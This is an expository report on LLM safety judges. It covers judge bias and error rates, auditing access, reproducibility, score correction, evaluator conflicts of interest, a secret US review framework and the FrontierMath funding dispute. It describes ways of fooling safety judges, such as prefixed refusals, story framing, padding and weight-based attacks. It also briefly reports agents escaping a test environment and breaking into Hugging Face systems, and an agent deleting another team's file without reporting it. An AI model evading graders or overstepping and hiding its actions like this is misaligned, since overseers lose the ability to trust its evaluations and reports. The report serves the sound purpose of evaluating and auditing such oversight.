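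Human labels can also be wrong. Gao found that adding a refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer changed many of the general-purpose judges' verdicts. Two people checked that the altered answers were still harmful, and in two cases the refusal misled one of them too.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Judges' tendency to favour their own family (models that the same developer built in a similar way) is hard to measure, because the family's answers may actually be better.

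In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families choose the better of two answers. Each family's answers came from a model of a different size from its judge, so no judge graded its own answers. On average, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support, 16 percentage points more than it gave the other families' answers. This gap overstates its favouritism, because the other three judges also liked Qwen's answers and gave them 54%. Compared with those judges, the Qwen judge's extra support was about 8 points. In the same comparison, the Yi judge also showed about 8 points of extra support for its own family, though it had seemed unbiased before. Across the four families, the extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

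The method requires knowing which family the judge belongs to and having verdicts from other judges on the same answers. If an operator keeps the judge's identity secret, outsiders can't make the comparison.

Judges can favour their own output even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, which a computer can check. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, but it wrongly passed failing code about 20 times as often when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would have a bias of that size, but could still look very accurate overall. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, favouritism moved scores by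 up to 10 points. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Most of this research is about judging the quality of answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), for example, judges ranked medical answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were slightly less likely to mark answers from their own family as unacceptable, but this didn't substantially change how the systems compared. Favouritism may therefore affect safety rankings less than quality rankings, though one benchmark is weak evidence.

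Even an open judge can have a bias that auditors can't explain from its weights. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 30,000 answers written by larger ones, then used the larger models as judges. In most pairings, each judge favoured the small model trained on that judge's answers, but there was almost no effect when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. A safety judge might similarly favour an unrelated company's system because the system was trained on the judge's output. To find out, an auditor would need to know about the system's training data, which most developers don't disclose.

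### What MLCommons reports about its own judge

MLCommons keeps its judge secret but is fairly candid about the judge's errors. Ghosh and colleagues state that these errors are the greatest source of error they have observed in AILuminate. The judge is an ensemble, and keeping its false-safe rate low has left it with a high false-unsafe rate. They use the two error rates to calculate a range for each system's score. The range is wider for systems that do worse, and it can cover more than one grade.

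They add that the reference system's score contains the same bias, which greatly reduces the effect on grades. This is true of an error that raises every score in the same proportion, but false-unsafe verdicts don't do that. Suppose the judge catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| System | True share of harmful answers | Measured share | Grade it deserves | Grade it gets |
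|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1% | 2.98% | – | – |
| A safer system | 0.4% | 2.39% | Very Good | Good |
| A more dangerous system | 3% | 4.94% | Poor | Fair |

The dangerous system gives three times as many harmful answers as the reference but scores only 1.66 times as high. The judge makes the same mistakes on all three systems, and those mistakes bring their scores closer together. The calculation also assumes that the judge flags harmless answers equally often for every system. It might flag more from a system with a blunt style, and then comparing against the reference would not remove the bias.

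An outsider can use the published formula to check that a given count of harmful answers leads to the right grade. They can also read the hazard definitions and object to them. But they can't measure either error rate themselves, test whether stories or apologies affect the ensemble's judgments, or find out whether the ensemble includes a model related to a system it grades.

Outsiders also can't confirm that the ensemble applies the rubric MLCommons publishes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their evaluations when given a definition of safety that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A judge may therefore be given the published rubric and still apply a different one.

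Even a judge that does respond to its instructions may respond to their wording more than their meaning. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and gave them to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the version, the judge marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful. For GPT-4.1's answers, the range was only 2.1 percentage points. So if the exact instructions stay secret, publishing the rubric and the judge model's name can still leave a wide range of possible results. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which version was most accurate.

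### Which findings needed the weights

In most of these studies the researchers had the judges' weights, but they could have reached nearly all of their conclusions without them.

| Finding | What the researchers needed from the judge | What else they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Near-chance accuracy on flagged answers (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | Verdicts | 6,642 human labels |
| More misses when answers read like stories (Eiras and colleagues) | Verdicts | Human labels for 100 answers and their rewritten versions |
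| Preference for apologies (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant) | Verdicts | Nothing, because the right verdict is a tie |
| Extra support for relatives (Awuni and colleagues) | Verdicts and the judge's family | Verdicts from other judges |
| A possible reason for that support (Awuni and colleagues) | The probability it gives each word | The same verdicts |
| Weakness to an attack computed from the weights (Gao) | Weights | Harmful answers that it had caught |

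Awuni and colleagues found that judges tend to favour text that is easy for them to predict, and that this accounts statistically for much of the favouritism. They couldn't have learned this from verdicts alone. Gao found that adding harmless text to an answer changed only 3.4% of the HarmBench classifier's correct "harmful" verdicts. An automated search that used the classifier's weights then changed 21 of the 30 verdicts Gao tried it on. This gives an idea of how much damage a leak would do, but little information about how often the judge is wrong on ordinary answers.

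Having the weights also let the researchers query the model as often as they wanted at very little cost. Gao ran the whole study on one free graphics processor. Nobody could suspend the researchers' accounts, raise the price or replace the model halfway through. The operator of a secret judge could offer the same conditions without releasing the weights, but it would have to choose to.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how these resources substitute for one another. They simulated auditors with different numbers of queries, amounts of computing power and levels of access to a model's inner workings. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access when the auditor had to estimate how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people. But access to the model's inner workings was decisive when the auditor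 had to detect whether a developer had replaced a classifier's real response with its response to some other input.

Estimating a judge's error rates resembles the two-group task, so an auditor should ask for query access and pay for labels. But an operator could cheat by connecting the auditor to a better judge than the one that produces the scores, and the auditor may not be able to detect this from queries alone. The simulations used small artificial classifiers for both tasks, so they are only a rough guide to auditing a large model.

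### Who gets queries, and how many

An auditor who wants to estimate a false-safe rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, needs roughly 460 harmful answers. If only 1% of a system's answers are harmful, finding that many means reading about 46,000. An auditor who can submit answers to the judge avoids most of this reading by starting with answers that people have already labelled, such as Gao's 596. Query access is therefore much more useful to an auditor than a list of verdicts on one system's answers.

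Access to a judge's verdicts is as useful to a developer who wants to game the judge as it is to an auditor. Suppose an auditor submits 500 harmful and 500 harmless answers. The individual verdicts could reveal up to 1,000 bits about the judge. But the auditor can calculate both error rates from the number of harmful answers the judge passed and the number of harmless ones it flagged. Each number has 501 possible values, so together they reveal at most 18 bits, fewer than the 30 bits in one AILuminate report. An operator could therefore allow audits that return only these two totals without revealing much about how the judge graded particular answers.

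Limiting the number of queries would not be enough to hide general weaknesses, such as whether stories fool the judge, because very little information is needed to reveal them. A useful audit has to look for these weaknesses, so the operator also has to consider who is asking. The obvious candidates are people who neither build nor sell the systems that the judge grades and who agree in advance on what they will publish. A developer who thinks the judge has wrongly flagged its answers also has a fair complaint, but a human reviewer can settle it without letting the developer query the judge.

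The auditor also needs some secrecy. If the operator sees the audit answers beforehand, it can train the judge on them, and a high score will no longer show that the judge is accurate. Querying the judge also reveals the answers to the operator, so the auditor needs a new test set for each audit. Labeling that set will usually cost far more than running the queries.

### Whether publishing faults helps developers cheat

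One objection is that a paper about a judge's faults also shows developers how to exploit them. For example, a developer who reads that a judge misses three times as many harmful answers when they look like stories would know to try that style.

But secrecy gives little protection against tricks that work on most judges. The apology, for example, moved 9 of the 11 judges by more than 2 percentage points in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's realistic test. Developers would learn little from a report that another judge has this weakness, but readers of the scores may not have suspected it.

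Auditors can also report the size of an error without immediately revealing how to cause it. They could announce at once that a judge's false-safe rate ranges from 12% to 36% depending on how a system writes, but share the details only with the operator until it has had a few months to respond. Security researchers often give software companies time in this way. The delay would still let readers learn most of what they need to know, while withholding what developers would most need to cheat.

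The objection is stronger if nobody uses the time to make repairs. Eiras and colleagues published their results on the HarmBench classifier in March 2025. In June 2026 Gao was testing the same classifier and still counted it among the tools that researchers use as judges. Openness seems to help more with finding faults than with fixing them. The makers of an open judge may have moved on to other work, and people who downloaded it will keep their old copies even if the makers release a better one. The operator of a secret judge can at least replace it everywhere at once.

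Publishing a judge's errors is worthwhile even if the judge is never fixed, because readers can discount its scores, or even correct them if they know its error rates. But readers have to know which judge produced a score. A study of Llama Guard 3 can't help anyone interpret a score from an ensemble that may or may not contain it.

### Whether a private audit would be enough

Another objection is that an operator could hire an auditor to find the same faults without making the judge public. This is largely right about what an auditor needs, since most of the findings above required only verdicts and labels. A private auditor could also see more than the public would. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving auditors deep access to AI companies' systems, risk assessments and decision logs, through secure channels and with legal safeguards. An operator can automate some of the work with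 RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness*, which edits answers in ways that should or shouldn't change a verdict and checks how the judge responds. In early tests, none of the four judges was reliable across all four benchmarks.

Auditors find only the errors they think to look for. In Gao's tests, adding harmless text hardly affected the HarmBench classifier. When Eiras and colleagues added a much longer harmless passage, the classifier's false-safe rate rose from 12% to 94%. An operator who relied only on Gao's tests might have concluded that the classifier was safe from this kind of manipulation.

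Estimates of its accuracy varied just as widely. It correctly graded 90% of Gao's answers, 83% of those in *Know Thy Judge*, and between 45% and 58% of the answers to unchanged requests in the two cases from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Each figure is correct for its own set of answers but would mislead someone who had only that figure. Three groups could study the same judge because none needed permission. The operator of a secret judge could hire three auditors, but it would have to pay for each and would choose them itself.

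The operator may also decide what the auditor can ask. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried it out in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed on beforehand with OpenAI, and they couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

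A better contract could avoid most of these restrictions. The auditor's right to publish matters most to readers of the scores, because an operator that learns of a fault privately can repair the judge without correcting the old scores. A private audit of TETRA would have found the shortened key in TEA1, which the manufacturers already knew about, but it would have helped the police forces using the radios only if the auditor had been free to tell them.

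## Reproducibility: comparing scores across laboratories and years

Suppose a benchmark reports that 8% of a system's answers were harmful last year and 5.3% this year. The system may have become safer, or the operator may have changed the judge. A reader with only the two scores can't tell which happened.

Checking a score can mean three things. Repeating a run means grading the same answers again with the same judge and settings. Reproducing a result means another laboratory runs the test itself and gets about the same score. Comparing scores over time means setting a new score beside an old one, often for a different system.

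Only the operator can repeat a run if the judge's weights are secret. If the weights are public but the instructions, threshold or combination rule is secret, another laboratory can run the same model and still get a different score. Hidden test prompts prevent exact reproduction, but a laboratory with an open judge can write similar prompts and check whether the systems rank in the same order. Comparing scores over time depends mainly on whether the operator discloses changes to the judge. A secret judge that never changes is a fairly good basis for comparison, but readers have to trust the operator's claim that it hasn't changed.

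Even an exact repeat of a test can produce different verdicts. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same model version and the randomness setting at zero. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 106 of the prompts (21.2%). The changes nearly cancelled out, so someone who saw only the totals would have thought the judge was stable.

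### Why two benchmarks chose open judges

HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) includes a judge designed so that other people could still run it years later. The team objected to commercial judges because companies can change them without warning and might withdraw them within a year. They still used GPT-4 to label thousands of answers, then trained Llama-2-13B on the ones where the two models disagreed, repeating the process 15 times. The finished classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 with another group's instructions.

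Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) made a similar choice for *JailbreakBench*, a benchmark for jailbreaks. They compared six judges on 300 answers that three experts had labelled. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 90.3% of the answers and Meta's Llama-3-70B on 90.7%. They chose Llama because GPT-4 was expensive and "subject to change". Other candidates would have given very different scores. The published error rates imply that the HarmBench classifier marked 49% of the answers as harmful and the original Llama Guard only 20%, while the experts marked about 37%.

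Both benchmarks had to deal with the risk that participants would tune their methods to a public judge. HarmBench forbids participants from optimising against its official classifier and provides a separate one for development, built from a different model and half of the training examples. Mazeika and colleagues report that the development classifier made 51 errors on their human-labelled answers and the official one made 41, with 26 in common. They consider the two classifiers distinct enough, but only about four errors would have coincided if the errors had been independent. A method that exploits the development classifier's mistakes will therefore often exploit the official one's too.

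JailbreakBench forbids participants from using its judge. The organisers cannot enforce this rule on people who can download the judge, so they also reserve the right to read the submitted jailbreaks and flag those with many false successes.

Laboratories that use the same open judge can still get different scores, because other settings matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which a tester cuts off each answer could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods. HarmBench fixed the limit at 512 tokens (word fragments), while JailbreakBench's default is 150. Chao and colleagues also saw scores for some open models differ by up to 3 percentage points depending on whether they ran the models on their own computers or rented them from a hosting company.

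The system being tested can also change. After JailbreakBench published its jailbreaks, the success rate of one attack on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models. With a fixed judge, readers could at least rule out a change in the grading as the cause.

### Open, commercial and secret judges compared

| | Repeating a run | Reproducing it elsewhere | Comparing scores over time |
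|---|---|---|---|
| Open judge fixed at one version | Anyone can, with small differences between computers | Anyone can, given the instructions and settings | Possible while people keep the files |
| Commercial model reached over the internet | Customers can, while the company offers that version | Customers can, given the instructions and settings | Possible until the company changes or withdraws the model |
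| Secret judge run by one body | Only the operator can | Nobody else can | Possible if the operator keeps the judge fixed or measures each change |

A secret judge can be better than a commercial one for comparisons over time, because an operator with the weights on its own computers decides when to replace them, whereas a commercial model's user does not. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, used twelve judges on a commercial platform. Some of the model names could later point to a different model, so the researchers had every judge grade the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the study to catch changes. One judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable after grading the Portuguese essays and never graded the English ones.

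Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 handle judges differently. AILuminate uses a secret ensemble, and one of aiXamine's tests uses the commercial model GPT-4o. *JudgeArena* (2026), software for running benchmarks with model judges, lets users choose the judge but supplies a default for each benchmark. It records the settings of every run in a file that users can share. *JudgeArena* warns that scores from different versions will probably not be comparable, and advises users to rerun every system instead of copying old scores from a table. An outsider with a score from a secret judge cannot follow this advice, because only the operator can run that judge again.

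*A Coin Flip for Safety* changes the questions instead of the judge. Its benchmark, ReliableBench, keeps only the 41 of 100 requests that judges graded most accurately, which raised their average accuracy to 70%. Different laboratories should agree more often on these requests, but the benchmark may leave out subtle harms that are hard to judge.

### Why a judge's name is not enough

Two laboratories that use the same judge model can get very different results if they give it different instructions. When Li and colleagues attacked translation judges, switching between three widely used sets of instructions changed Llama-3.1-8B's average failure rate by up to about 42 percentage points. The instructions that protected Llama-3.1-8B best were the worst of the three for Mistral-7B, so a laboratory that doesn't know which instructions another one used can't make up for that by picking the ones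 with the best reputation.

This result concerns resistance to attacks on translation judges, not accuracy on safety tests. But Zhang showed, using 12 versions of a safety judge's instructions, that instructions also matter without an attack. Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions. The total fell by 4.09 points, and the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in simple reruns.

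An operator who wants others to reproduce a score should publish the judge's name, model version, settings and exact instructions. Operators who won't publish these details can still help readers interpret the score by publishing the judge's error rates.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

Doctors have a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is using an imperfect test. The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses two figures. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, or 1 minus the false-safe rate. Specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes, or 1 minus the false-unsafe rate. The observed rate is the share of answers that the judge marks as harmful. In these terms, the earlier formula for it becomes:

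observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose last year's judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. An observed rate of 8% then corresponds to a true rate of (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. If this year's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98, the observed rate for the same system will be 0.95 × 3.5% + 0.02 × 96.5%, or about 5.3%. The published rate would fall by a third even though the system was no safer.

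The correction can also reconcile scores from different judges. Correcting Llama Guard's 20% and the HarmBench classifier's 49% with the error rates in *JailbreakBench* brings both to about 37%, the experts' figure. They have to match here because the error rates come from the same 300 answers as the scores. The corrected scores might not match on another system's answers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction and publishes both raw and corrected rates. It used a GPT-5.4 judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those error rates, a raw rate of 5% becomes about 2.1%, while a raw rate of 20% hardly changes. Safety scores are often low, so the correction matters a great deal.

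Low rates are also the hardest to correct precisely. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the margin of error that allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. If the operator graded 12,000 answers and estimated sensitivity and specificity from 200 harmful and 200 harmless human-labelled answers, the corrected 3.5% would have a margin of roughly 3.5 points either way, so the true rate could be from about 0% to 7%.

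Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling more of whichever kind of answer contributes most to the margin, which here means harmless ones. Even so, the operator would need about 3,500 labelled harmless answers to reduce the margin to one point. If people instead read 3,500 random answers from the system, they could estimate the true rate to within about 0.6 points without using a judge.

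Lee and colleagues show more generally that human labels alone are often more precise than a corrected judge. This was true of all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark built from people's votes between pairs of answers. When harm rates are low, the correction saves labour only if an operator can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for many systems.

### When the operator replaces the judge

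An overlap run, in which the old and new judges grade the same answers, takes less work than measuring error rates because it needs no human labels. It would also reveal little about either judge. In the example, the operator would give last year's stored answers to the new judge, which would mark 5.3% as harmful. The old judge had marked 8%. Readers could then see that the whole apparent improvement came from the change of judge.

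A newer judge isn't necessarily better or stricter. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges from two model families and found that only one upgrade reliably improved accuracy. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open judges score the same proposals for machine-learning research. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma judge was stricter on a set of specially chosen proposals, but the difference on a wider set was small enough to be due to chance.

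The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, and the defects it listed still distinguished good proposals from flawed ones, so the problem was in converting the assessments into scores. Someone who compared only the average scores would have concluded that the judge had become more lenient.

Zhang and Yang suggest an overlap run of about 200 gradings before an operator adopts a new version of the judge. If the scores have bunched together, as with Mistral, the operator should not use the new version. If the order of the answers has changed more than it does in reruns, the operator should regrade the old answers. If all the scores have shifted but the order is the same, a simple conversion is enough.

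A safety judge that returns only "safe" or "harmful" needs a similar check, because two judges can each flag 8% of answers and disagree about which ones. The overlap run should also use the same kind of answers and the exact instructions that the benchmark uses. The Mistral judge's scores spread out somewhat when Zhang and Yang reworded the instructions, and its scores for computer code didn't bunch together.

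If the operator of a secret judge publishes its error rates and overlap runs, readers can distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the system being graded, and they can estimate the true rate of harm. They still can't repeat the run themselves, so they have to trust the operator's figures.

### When error rates differ between systems

The correction assumes that the judge makes each kind of mistake equally often on the answers used to measure its error rates and on the answers it is grading. Lee and colleagues show that the share of harmful answers can differ between the two sets without causing bias, but that a difference in error rates does cause bias. The assumption is doubtful for safety judges, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that their accuracy varied with the system and the attack.

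Suppose a second system also gives harmful answers 3.5% of the time, but has a blunt style that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.92. The judge will flag 10.9% of its answers, compared with 8% for the first system. If the operator corrects both scores using the first system's error rates, the second system will appear to give harmful answers 6.9% of the time, almost twice its true rate. The correction widens the gap between two equally safe systems from 2.9 points to 3.4.

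The gap grows because the correction divides it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here. It would grow more with a less accurate judge. If sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.5, the correction would double any false difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that using one set of error rates for several models can bias comparisons between them.

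Li (*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, 2026) measured the problem using AI systems that repair software, where tests can show whether each repair worked. Three judges compared 20 pairs of successive versions on 250 tasks. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's error rates differed detectably between the two versions in a way that affected the result. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Some of that increase may be sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies.

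Judges also wrongly accepted more of the failed repairs from more capable systems. If safety judges behave similarly, relying on old error rates will make newer systems look safer than they are, though Li's study doesn't test this.

An overlap run on old answers can't detect the problem because, as Li points out, regrading a fixed set of answers shows whether the judge has changed, not whether it is accurate on a new system's answers. The operator also needs people to label some of the new answers. With human labels for both versions on 80 tasks, Li found that adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the comparison's margin of error by only 5%, so nearly all of the precision came from the human labels.

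## Who keeps the secret, and from whom

Who runs a secret judge affects how far readers should trust its scores. For example, a judge might pass most harmful answers that begin with a disclaimer. A developer that runs this judge on its own system benefits from the fault and is in the best position to find it. If a government laboratory runs the judge and no developer has seen it, developers are much less likely to exploit the fault to distort the scores, but the laboratory may never discover it.

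A developer that grades its own system has a reason to tolerate false-safe errors, because they help it release the product. Its employees might notice, or an outside reviewer it lets in. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and published its disagreements. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of misaligned reasoning that wouldn't be obvious from Anthropic's tests.

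A paid evaluator doesn't sell the system it tests, but it has a reason to be lenient because it wants its customers to come back. If it also sells protection against attacks, it has a reason to be harsh, because alarming scores help sell that protection. Another evaluator testing the same systems might notice either bias.

A non-profit consortium such as MLCommons has no shareholders, but its members include AI companies and it needs developers to keep taking part. Rivalry among these companies offers some protection, because each would object to a judge that favoured a competitor if it could see enough of the judge to tell.

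Governments may judge models too strictly, because officials fear blame for an attack that a dangerous model made possible, or too leniently, because they fear blame for delaying a safe model and slowing the industry. Officials may also want to reward or punish particular companies. A company can often recognise a wrong verdict on its own system, but may not want to challenge the agency that will review its next one. Courts, legislators and official inspectors are better placed to object, because they can demand documents.

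### What evaluators publish and hide

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model. The card gives scores and describes the tests, but often leaves out the prompts and the judge's exact instructions. Government institutes vary more. In 2024 the British institute, UK AISI, reported results for five language models without naming them, as Kaiyom and colleagues noted. It had said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. But it also offers a free program for running tests, Inspect, whose public code includes the standard grading instructions. The US government has gone further and withheld the whole framework under which it reviews advanced models.

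| Evaluator | What it publishes | What it hides | From whom | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | Results for each model | Test items | Anyone who might train on them | To keep them out of training data |
| Anthropic's system cards | Scores and descriptions of tests | Many prompts and grading details | Rivals and the public | Some safety material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive |
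| UK AISI | Selected results and testing software | Details of its methods | Developers and the public | To prevent manipulation |
| MLCommons (AILuminate) | Rubric and grades | The judge and the official prompts | Developers and the public | To stop developers copying the judge |
| US government | The order that set up its review | The framework and the benchmarks | The public and most small developers | National security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege |
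| HarmBench | Prompts, judge and instructions | Nothing | – | – |

Only the reasons given by MLCommons and UK AISI would clearly justify hiding a judge from the developers it grades. The front page of Gray Swan's tracker doesn't mention judges.

Some evidence suggests that publishing prompts can distort a test, though not always in the developer's favour. Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, compared a published prompt with reworded versions of it. Llama 3.3 refused most of the reworded versions but broke the rules about 85% of the time on the original. Qwen 3 almost never broke them on the reworded versions but did so about 30% of the time on the original. Libert and Henselmans suspect that the models had met the prompt in training and learned a bad response to it. Alternatively, people may circulate certain prompts because they work unusually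 well. Either way, the published wording would make these two models look more dangerous than they usually are.

Anthropic advises people who build tests of user wellbeing to check their graders against labels from human experts and report the agreement. It also suggests they consider grading with a different model from the one under test. A system card could include the level of agreement and whether the grader was a different model, and neither would help anyone game the judge.

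### Gray Swan's different roles

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers companies findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A company that Gray Swan ranks publicly may therefore also be a current or prospective customer.

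It is also working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. This doesn't seem to have led to a flattering score for Nvidia, whose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest ranked model to break in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026. Attackers broke it in 11.4% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for the hardest model.

The tracker's list of changes shows a less obvious conflict of interest. In December 2026 Gray Swan added results for a version of the same Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". Cygnet is Gray Swan's name for its own models, which it builds to resist attacks, so the company appears to be grading something it helped to make. A worse score for the ordinary version makes the Cygnet version look more impressive. Nothing suggests that Gray Swan has adjusted either score, but readers would have more reason to trust the comparison if another laboratory had graded both versions.

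Some of its verdicts also depend on judgement. Faisal describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it. Gray Swan counts this as cheating, but somebody else might call it carelessness. The company publishes results for each test environment and invites people to report errors, so a developer can see roughly where its agent lost points. To dispute such a verdict, the developer would also need to see what the agent did.

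Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

### The US government's undisclosed framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and security. It gave three agencies, including the National Security Agency, 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), another law firm's summary, advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30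 days of government access before a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* emphasises that the order disclaims any authority to require a licence.

The White House finished its AI framework by August 1 but would not say what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On August 4 it went through the framework with staff from large technology companies. Three unnamed people said the policy would not apply to models whose weights are public (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*).

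Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the companies taking part, and the legal authority the government was relying on. On September 1 it sued in federal court in Washington over what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). In the group's own account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. Allen adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before.

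A week later, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the coalition argued that secrecy would strengthen the largest companies because officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. If open models are exempt, their makers had less need to see the framework. The complaint is stronger for a small company with a closed model, which can't tell whether the review will cover its next release.

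The government first released 132 pages, almost all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that two senior officials had taken part in the discussions. In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The administration then declined to produce the key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

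Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) covers the refusal, which came in an October 30 letter with an index describing each withheld record. The framework is a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government also withheld a seven-page draft of an executive order and 46 pages of messages to AI companies listing the "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release. It argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and that it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments as of November 6.

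The dispute may not involve a safety judge. Neither the public descriptions of the order nor the index mentions a model that grades answers, and hacking tests often don't need one, because a program can check whether the AI broke into the target computer. The case is still relevant because some of the companies most likely to face the review have seen the secret framework, while the public hasn't. Fear that companies would game the review therefore can't explain the secrecy, and the government hasn't given that as a reason.

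Secrecy is easier to defend for the classified benchmarks than for the framework. A foreign military could learn from the benchmarks which attacks worry the United States, and a developer could train on them. The framework is a seven-page description of a voluntary procedure and probably contains few such details, if any. The government could follow Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing the framework and keeping the benchmarks secret, but it says in its letter that it can't release any part of the 60 pages separately. In a records case, the court may read the documents in private to decide whether that is true, so a neutral reader may see the framework even if the public never does.

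### FrontierMath and its sponsor

A similar dispute arose over FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability that the research institute Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. It consisted of hundreds of original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch kept nearly all of them private so that AI companies couldn't train on them. A program checked each final answer, so no judge could bias the scores.

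On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark, where no earlier model had exceeded about 2%. Around the same time, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, along with their solutions. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying for them. Epoch apologised for not being more open and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

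Even a company that keeps such a promise can benefit from having the problems. It can test several versions of a model on them and announce the best, or notice that its models fail at one branch of mathematics and write its own training problems in that branch. Competitors without the problems couldn't do either. People who believed the problems were secret from every AI company would also have taken the 25% as stronger evidence than it was.

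When Epoch tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had changed the set of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

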